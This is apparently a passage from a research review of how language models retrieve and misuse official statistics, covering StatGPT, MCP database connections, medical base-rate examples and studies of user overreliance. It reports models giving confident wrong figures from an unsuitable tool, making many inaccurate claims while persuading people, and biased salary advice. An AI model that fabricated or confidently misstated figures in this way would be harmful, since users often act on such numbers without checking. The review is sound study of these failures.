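Data Commons also covered countries unevenly. In 2024 it had over 180,000 statistical variables for the United States, far fewer for other rich countries, and fewer still for the rest of the world. Models recall American statistics better than Nigerian ones, so a lookup system with this coverage would help least with the countries whose statistics models recall worst.

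### How StatGPT queries a database

In StatGPT, the IMF system that gives the paper by Tebrake and colleagues its title, the model writes a query to retrieve the figure from a database instead of producing it from memory. The queries use SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata Exchange), an international standard for describing and requesting statistical data.

An SDMX dataset has a fixed set of dimensions, such as country, indicator and frequency, and each dimension has a list of permitted codes. A query picks a code for each dimension and adds a period. For Canada's gross government debt in 2024, the query to the *World Economic Outlook* needs roughly this information:

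| Dimension | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Country | CAN | Canada |
| Indicator | GGXWDG_NGDP | Gross government debt as a percentage of GDP |
| Frequency | A | Annual |
| Period | 2024 | The year of the figure |

As the Market Research Society describes the system, StatGPT works in four steps:

1. A language model translates the user's question into an SDMX query.
2. Software sends the query to the organisation that holds the data.
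3. The organisation's database returns the figures in a structured format.
4. A language model uses them to write the answer.

Tebrake and colleagues state that users receive the exact published figures "every time". This claim is reasonable for the third step, because a database returns the value stored under the codes it receives. The fourth step is probably reliable too, since even the DataGemma system copied about 99% of its figures correctly.

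The claim is weakest for the first step. If a user asks for "government debt", the model has to choose between gross and net debt. The indicator codes differ by one letter (GGXWDG_NGDP for gross, GGXWDN_NGDP for net), but in Tebrake's example the figures differ by more than 25 points. The wrong code would still return an exact, published figure.

Models can also struggle to write a working query. When Mendoza and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to write queries for two US government databases, only 17% of its queries were valid. That rate does not apply to StatGPT, whose software is designed to help with this task.

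The Market Research Society considers the approach sound and recommends testing it on British data. But in mid-2025, Nellis and Furness had seen only demonstrations of StatGPT, which was not yet connected to Britain's main sources, so their support is not independent evidence of its accuracy.

### Database connections for ordinary chatbots

An ordinary chatbot can query a database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting models to outside data sources. The organisation that holds the data provides a server, which gives the model a list of tools with a description of each and the inputs it requires. For the question about Wayne County, the model would choose the tool for PLACES data and supply the year, the health measure and the county. The server would then write the query and return the result.

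Google introduced a connection of this kind for Data Commons in September 2025. In February 2026 it added an online version that users do not have to run themselves (Moscoe, 2026, *Access public data insights faster*). The US Census Bureau has also released a public server, according to Paubox's *Feds adopt open-source protocol to connect AI chatbots with public data*.

In a pilot, Mendoza and colleagues measured how much such connections can help. They built servers for PLACES and USAspending, a database of federal spending, and ran three rounds of tests in July and August 2025.

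| Test | Model | PLACES | USAspending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving figures, no connection | GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1% correct | 0% correct |
| Database response supplied in the prompt | GPT-4.1 | Nearly all correct | Nearly all correct |
| Connection to the database | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% correct | 89.5% correct |

The report's headline accuracy of 95% is roughly the average of the last row. The first and last rows are not directly comparable because the models and questions differ. But the improvement is real, because Claude Sonnet 4 gave no figures for PLACES when it took the final test without the connection. On USAspending, the 89.5% is 17 correct answers out of 19, and one of the two failures happened because part of the government's database was offline.

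The server's tools could answer all 19 of those questions. The team also asked three questions for which it had built no suitable tool. Claude sometimes gave no answer to these without the connection, but once connected it sometimes used an unsuitable tool and gave a wrong answer instead. Three questions are too few to estimate how often this happens, but it matters because users are more likely to trust a figure that appears to come from an official database.

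Models can also mislead users by explaining a dataset well and then giving the wrong figure from it. In the first round, ChatGPT correctly answered 93% of the questions about PLACES's methods, and Gemini 88%. Tyagi, Blagg and Gutierrez, of the Urban Institute, similarly found that models explained terms in education and workforce data well but did much worse when asked for the enrolment of a particular school or the earnings of graduates from a particular programme.

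A connection to a data source helps only if the model uses it properly. *LLM within MCP Matters* (2026) tested 24 Claude, Gemini and GPT models on a server for legal information. The server's instructions included a lookup table of frequently used identifiers so that models would not have to search for them. Without a search tool, 23 of the 24 models used the table at least 98% of the time, but nine models used it less than 15% of the time when a search tool was available.

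Together, three changes to the server's instructions raised the rate to at least 86% for 20 models, though some of the changes made certain models worse when used alone. Searching again is not necessarily an error, and the test did not involve statistics. But statistical databases also depend on lists of codes, and a model that does not use the list it was given may choose the wrong code.

Other claims of high accuracy are hard to assess. America's DataHub Consortium's *AI Chatbot* (2026), a summary of a US government pilot, reports 100% accuracy in returning federal statistics. The summary does not say how many questions the team asked, who chose them or what counted as correct. By contrast, *Query data interactively with an AI agent*, a guide from Google's Data Commons updated in November 2026, warns that applications using its server can make mistakes and tells users to double-check the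 responses.

### Exact figures for the wrong question

Suppose a model gets each of the five steps in the Wayne County example right 95% of the time (an invented rate), and errors at different steps are independent. It then gets all five steps right 0.95⁵ of the time, or 77%. If a database removes every error in reading the table cell, the result rises only to 0.95⁴, or 81%. A database connection that also helps the model choose the source, definition and period, as a well-designed tool can, produces larger gains.

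Much of that help has to come from metadata, the descriptions agencies attach to their figures. In Data Stewards' *Research Radar StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data*, Stefaan Verhulst and Adam Zable warn that poor metadata can lead a system to return the wrong series, unit or period. For example, it may treat "inflation" as whichever price index is easiest to find. FCSM, a US government committee on statistical methods, likewise advises agencies to give AI systems detailed context about each data element, not just a machine-readable file.

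In one experiment with Census Bureau data, the server also added expert advice on how to use the figures. According to Glama's *Implications for Federal Statistical Agencies*, three AI judges from different companies consistently preferred answers written with this advice. However, the test had only 39 questions, and the judges' preference doesn't establish that the figures were right, because a judge can prefer an answer for explaining its limits well.

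People make the same kind of mistake, including when they write reference answers. One question in the US government pilot is which Florida county has the most adults with depression. The reference answer is Bradford County, with 5,110, or Putnam County, with 14,934 on the age-adjusted measure. But the same set of questions lists 193,043 adults with asthma in Miami-Dade County, or 9.0% of adults there, which implies about 2.1 million adults in total. Putnam could have more adults with depression only if fewer than 0.7% of adults in Miami-Dade had it. The pilot lists Putnam elsewhere as the county with the highest age-adjusted *rate*, so the reference answer seems to confuse the highest rate with the largest number, and a model that answered correctly would have been marked wrong.

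*AfriEconQA* contains a subtler example. One question asks for the projected share of Malawi's population with access to grid electricity by 2030, and the reference answer is 30%. In the World Bank report, 30% is the government's goal rather than a forecast, a difference that would matter to someone planning a business in Malawi.

Database queries have an advantage over web search because the query records which statistic was retrieved. If a chatbot shows the dataset, indicator, place and period next to the figure, a user who wanted net debt can see that the figure is for gross debt. The user couldn't tell this from "123.3%" alone, even if it matched the published figure.

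## How wrong figures affect advice

People often ask for a figure because they have to decide something, such as whether to take a job, start a treatment or fund a programme. The argument that wrong figures lead to bad advice has three premises:

1. The advice depends on the figure.
2. The error is large enough to change the decision.
3. The user does not correct the error.

All three premises have to be true in the same case. Accuracy tests measure the size of the errors, which is only part of the second premise. Few studies have looked at what people do with the figures.

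### Advice that depends on a figure

A wrong figure does not always change the advice. In an example from Plečko and colleagues, a tired 45-year-old woman asks a chatbot how likely she is to have diabetes. If she is only deciding whether to have a blood test, the figure hardly matters, because the test is cheap and safe enough to be worth having whether her risk is 5% or 15%. The figure would matter more if the next step were expensive or risky.

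Other advice depends entirely on one official number. In an example from *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, had to set monthly wages for new employees. The prompt suggested 2,180 yuan, and the model raised this to the legal minimum of 2,320. The suggested wage was only 6% too low, but paying it would have broken the law. A model that recalled an earlier, lower minimum could easily recommend an illegal wage.

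An experiment on intensive care comes closest to testing the first premise directly. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a patient's current data and an earlier estimate of the risk that the patient would need a ventilator. When they raised only the earlier estimate from 10% to 90%, the model's new estimate rose by 26 percentage points on average. A number in the prompt can therefore shift a model's judgement even when the patient's condition is the same. But the number was an earlier assessment of that patient, not a population statistic, and the model predicted ventilation barely better than chance. Zeng and Zhang measured prediction errors and did not ask for treatment advice.

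*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that the same models overestimated pay for AI-related jobs and favored AI in their advice. The study asked 11 models, without search, to estimate the pay for about 2,000 US jobs. They overestimated it by 11.0% for AI-related jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by 10.2%, although in the records the AI jobs paid just 2.7% more than their matches. In a separate experiment, 75% of the models' lists of recommendations on careers, study, investment and start-ups included AI, usually first.

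An error of this size could change a decision. Suppose someone earning $100,000 is considering a $20,000 course to qualify for an AI job. Ignoring tax and interest, a 2.7% raise would repay the course in about seven and a half years, and a 10.2% raise would repay it in about two. However, the study does not show that the wage estimates caused the recommendations. The models might recommend AI careers even with the correct wages, because so much recent writing promotes them. Actual salaries can also be higher than the reference values, which are prevailing wages from employers' applications to hire foreign workers.

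Sometimes the advice is itself a figure, such as a target salary. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked four models what salary a job candidate should aim for. The candidates were identical except for their first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher targets for men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. No official figure gives the right target, so the experiment can't show which recommendation was wrong. It also did not measure what candidates go on to ask for or earn.

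None of these experiments replaced a correct official statistic with a wrong one and compared the resulting advice. A researcher could do this by asking a model for the same advice twice, once with the official figure in the prompt and once with the figure the model recalls.

### When an error changes a decision

Medicine is a clear test of the second premise, because doctors can calculate how a base rate changes what a test result means. According to *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, clinicians often overestimate or underestimate the pre-test probability, which is the chance of disease before a test, and misdiagnose patients as a result.

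Consider a test that is 90% sensitive, so it detects 90% of people who have a disease, and 90% specific, so it clears 90% of people who do not. If the base rate is b, the probability of disease is

after a positive result: 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.1(1 − b))

after a negative result: 0.1b / (0.1b + 0.9(1 − b))

Suppose the true base rate is 40% but a model puts it at 18%. The gap is realistic, since it matches the difference between the median true value and the median answer on the US health survey questions in Hobor and colleagues' test. For 1,000 people, the two base rates give:

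| Base rate | Ill and test positive | Healthy and test positive | Chance of disease after a positive result | Chance of disease after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 162 | 82 | 66% | 2% |
| 40% | 360 | 60 | 86% | 7% |

Whether the difference matters depends on the treatment threshold, the probability above which treating is better than not treating. If treating an ill person brings a benefit B and treating a healthy person does a harm H, the threshold is

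H / (H + B)

A treatment that helps the ill three times as much as it harms the healthy is worth giving when the chance of illness is above 25%. If the harm is three times the benefit, that threshold is 75%.

| Treatment threshold | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Treat with either base rate | Treat only if the base rate is 40% |
| 25% | Treat with either base rate | Do not treat with either |
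| 75% | Treat only if the base rate is 40% | Do not treat with either |
| 90% | Do not treat with either | Do not treat with either |

After a positive result, the model's error changes the decision only if the threshold for treatment lies between 66% and 86%, as it might for a risky operation. After a negative result, the error changes the decision only if the threshold lies between 2% and 7%, as it might for a safe drug against a dangerous disease. For many treatments, a base rate less than half the true value would lead to the same decision as the correct one.

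Without any test, the same error would change the decision whenever the threshold for treatment is between 18% and 40%, as it is when treatment helps the ill two or three times as much as it harms the healthy. Better evidence makes the base rate less important. With a test that is 99% sensitive and 99% specific, a positive result would mean a 96% chance of disease at the lower base rate and 99% at the higher one. Wrong base rates are therefore most dangerous when people have little other information, and people often ask chatbots in that situation.

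### Errors that multiply

Policy estimates often multiply several figures, and their errors multiply too. Suppose a district has 2 million people, 10% of them have a condition, and treatment costs $300 each. The total cost is

2,000,000 × 0.10 × $300 = $60 million

If all three figures are 20% too high, the estimate comes to about $104 million, which is 1.2³, or about 1.73, times the true cost. A health ministry with $80 million to spend would reject a programme it could afford, although no single figure was badly wrong.

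Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the population is 20% too high, the prevalence 20% too low and the cost correct, the estimate is $57.6 million, only 4% below the true value. Three independent errors of about 20% each typically combine to an error of roughly 35% (√3 × 20%). But errors from one model may not be independent. A model that uses figures from a richer country for a poorer one could overstate both the cost of treatment and the share of people who receive it.

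Larger errors compound faster when figures are multiplied together. In *WorldBench*, the average error for Sub-Saharan Africa was equivalent to giving nearly double the correct figure, or just over half of it. Multiplying three figures with errors of that size in the same direction would make an estimate more than six times too high or too low.

Errors that affect every option equally do not change how the options rank. If a model gives double the true prevalence for each of two districts, a planner who wants to start with the worse-affected district will still choose correctly, but a budget based on those figures will be twice what it should be.

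### Doctors' and models' probabilities

In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's estimates of the probability of disease, including how far each estimate moved after a test, with those of 553 US clinicians from an earlier survey and with reference ranges from published research. They ran each of five cases through GPT-4 100 times. The table shows median estimates.

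| Case | Reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before the test | 25–42% | 72% | 80% |
| Pneumonia, after a positive result | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer, before the test | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% |
| Breast cancer, after a positive result | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Cardiac ischaemia, before the test | 1–4% | 3% | 10% |
| Cardiac ischaemia, after a positive result | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
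| Urinary infection, before the test | 0–1% | 26% | 20% |
| Urinary infection, after a positive result | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |
| Hypothetical disease, after a positive result | 2% | 2% | 95% |

In every case, GPT-4's estimates had a smaller average error than the clinicians', both before the test and after a negative result. This is partly because its answers varied less. For urinary infection before the test, its median estimate was further from the truth than the clinicians', but its average error was smaller because some clinicians gave very high estimates.

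After a positive test result, GPT-4 was more accurate than the clinicians in two cases, about as accurate in two, and less accurate in one, the urinary infection case. The question described that case as an infection, but the patient only had bacteria in the urine without symptoms. Some clinicians noticed this, but GPT-4 apparently didn't account for it.

The table also shows that a correct base rate does not guarantee a correct final probability. GPT-4's 3% for cardiac ischaemia (reduced blood flow to the heart) was within the reference range before the test, but its 69% after a positive result was far too high. Going from 3% to 69% means raising the odds about seventyfold, whereas the reference ranges imply that a positive result only doubles or triples them. Looking up the base rate would not have corrected this error. For breast cancer, GPT-4's starting estimate was at least three times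 too high, but its final estimate was within the reference range because it also understated how much a positive result should raise the odds.

A later model showed largely the same pattern. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on the same cases. Its probabilities were about as accurate as GPT-4's, except for the cardiac stress test, where they were closer to the reference range. But on five other cases about managing patients, o1-preview had a median score of 86%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 and 34% for physicians using conventional resources.

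Management advice thus improved greatly while probability estimates hardly changed. The comparison is rough because the two sets of cases differ, but it weakens the first premise for medicine. A model can recommend the right test by following clinical guidelines, without a good estimate of how likely the disease is. Neither study measured outcomes for patients who received the advice.

### Whether users correct the figure

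The most direct evidence on the third premise, which is about people, comes from *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), a study of how people respond to confident wording. Bilingual participants saw difficult geography questions with the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. Each person saw half of the questions in English and half in French, German or Japanese.

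When the opening expressed strong certainty, participants relied on the answer 65% of the time on average. Rathi and colleagues also measured how often models were wrong when they used such wording, and multiplied the two rates to estimate the chance that a person would rely on a confident wrong answer:

| Language | Relied on confident wording | GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | Estimated risk with GPT-4o | Estimated risk with Llama 3.1 8B |
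|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% | 25.2% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% | 34.2% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% | 55.0% |

Models hedged more often in Japanese than in English, but participants were also more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese. A hedge that prompts an English reader to check a figure may therefore have less effect when translated into Japanese.

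The risks in the table are rough estimates because the error rates come from multiple-choice exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia. Participants also never saw the answers, so they could not reject an implausible one. Someone who reads that 40% of Americans are unemployed may well check, whatever the wording, but few people would question 4.6% when the true figure is 4.0%. The study's models are from 2024, and newer ones may be wrong less often when they sound certain, which would reduce the risk even if people trusted them just as much.

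### Persuasion with many facts

A reply is harder to check when it contains many figures. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models try to persuade nearly 77,000 British adults on political issues. They gave the models different instructions and measured how far people's opinions moved on a 100-point scale. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive.

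The fact-heavy conversations also tended to be less accurate. The team used a model with web search to check about 467,000 claims and found that 81% were accurate. On a sample, the model's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, of which 62% were accurate, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, of which 78% were accurate. The instruction to use facts therefore raised the average number of inaccurate claims per conversation from about two to more than nine.

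The inaccuracy was probably a side effect of producing so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the team told Llama 3.1 405B to make information up, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, so a model could in principle be just as persuasive with correct figures.

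*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, tested whether listeners could tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People were also as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a typical conversation took 14 minutes, so a listener who wanted to verify everything would have had less than half a minute per claim.

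These two studies are strong evidence that people fail to notice inaccurate claims in conversation, but weaker evidence about official statistics. The researchers counted all checkable claims, not only figures, and instructed the models to persuade. The participants had no personal decision at stake, so they had little reason to check the claims. The shift in opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants contacted again five to ten months later. Fading helps less when someone has already acted on a wrong figure, for example by accepting a low salary.

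People sometimes resist what a model tells them, but not necessarily because it is wrong. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Portraying ChatGPT as politically biased made it less persuasive, so distrust here made people less likely to give up a false belief. Scepticism about a model protects users from wrong figures only if it depends on how accurate the model is.

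### What people would otherwise believe

A wrong figure from a model can still be more accurate than what the user believed before. If someone thinks 30% of a country's residents are immigrants and the official figure is 14%, an answer of 17% removes most of the error (these numbers are invented). So whether a model's errors make advice worse depends on what the person would have used instead, such as a search engine, a doctor or a guess.

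Experts make large errors with base rates too. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found that many surgeons neglected them to some degree. In one of its examples, a patient has a 5% chance of a broken scaphoid, a bone in the wrist, and a scan is 85% sensitive and 75% specific. A positive scan raises the chance to only about 15%, so a surgeon who relies on the scan alone may treat a fracture that is probably not there. A model that wrongly used a base rate of 10% would get 27%, which is nearly twice the correct answer but still low enough that the bone is probably not broken.

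A model can also improve decisions overall even if some of its figures are wrong. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians using conventional resources scored 75% on diagnostic cases. Those who received an AI's opinion before forming their own scored 85%, and those who received it afterwards scored 82%. The AI alone scored 87%. The trial measured performance on test cases, not patients' health, and the scores do not show how much the clinicians relied on the AI's probabilities.

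The public also misjudges social statistics. *Interplay between social contact and media exposure* (2026) examines why Americans overestimate their country's racial diversity. In the climate survey, people greatly underestimated how many others would give up income to fight global warming. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* tested whether models could predict those guesses, not the true share, so it does not show that models estimate public opinion more accurately than the public does.

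None of these studies directly compares people and models on crime or immigration by asking both for the same official figures and scoring the answers against the same reference values. Which group would do better probably depends on the figure. In the study by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, GPT-4o recalled past US unemployment rates to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, an accuracy few people could match. A local health worker, however, might estimate the fertility rate of a Nigerian state better than any model.

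Models can make larger errors than people. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether people and models see links between groups and behaviours that the evidence does not support. In one task, people chose the smaller of two groups 46% of the time. The models' average was 31 percentage points lower, because they linked frequent behaviours too strongly with the group that appeared more often. If a similar bias affects estimates of crime by ethnic group, a model could reinforce a user's misperception.

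Averages can also hide rare but serious errors. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* compared how 11 models and eight clinicians sorted 30 patient descriptions into three classes of heart risk. Five models agreed with the expert classification at least as well as the clinicians did on average. But several of the models' answers were wrong by two classes, placing a patient in the lowest class instead of the highest or the reverse, and no clinician made an error that large.
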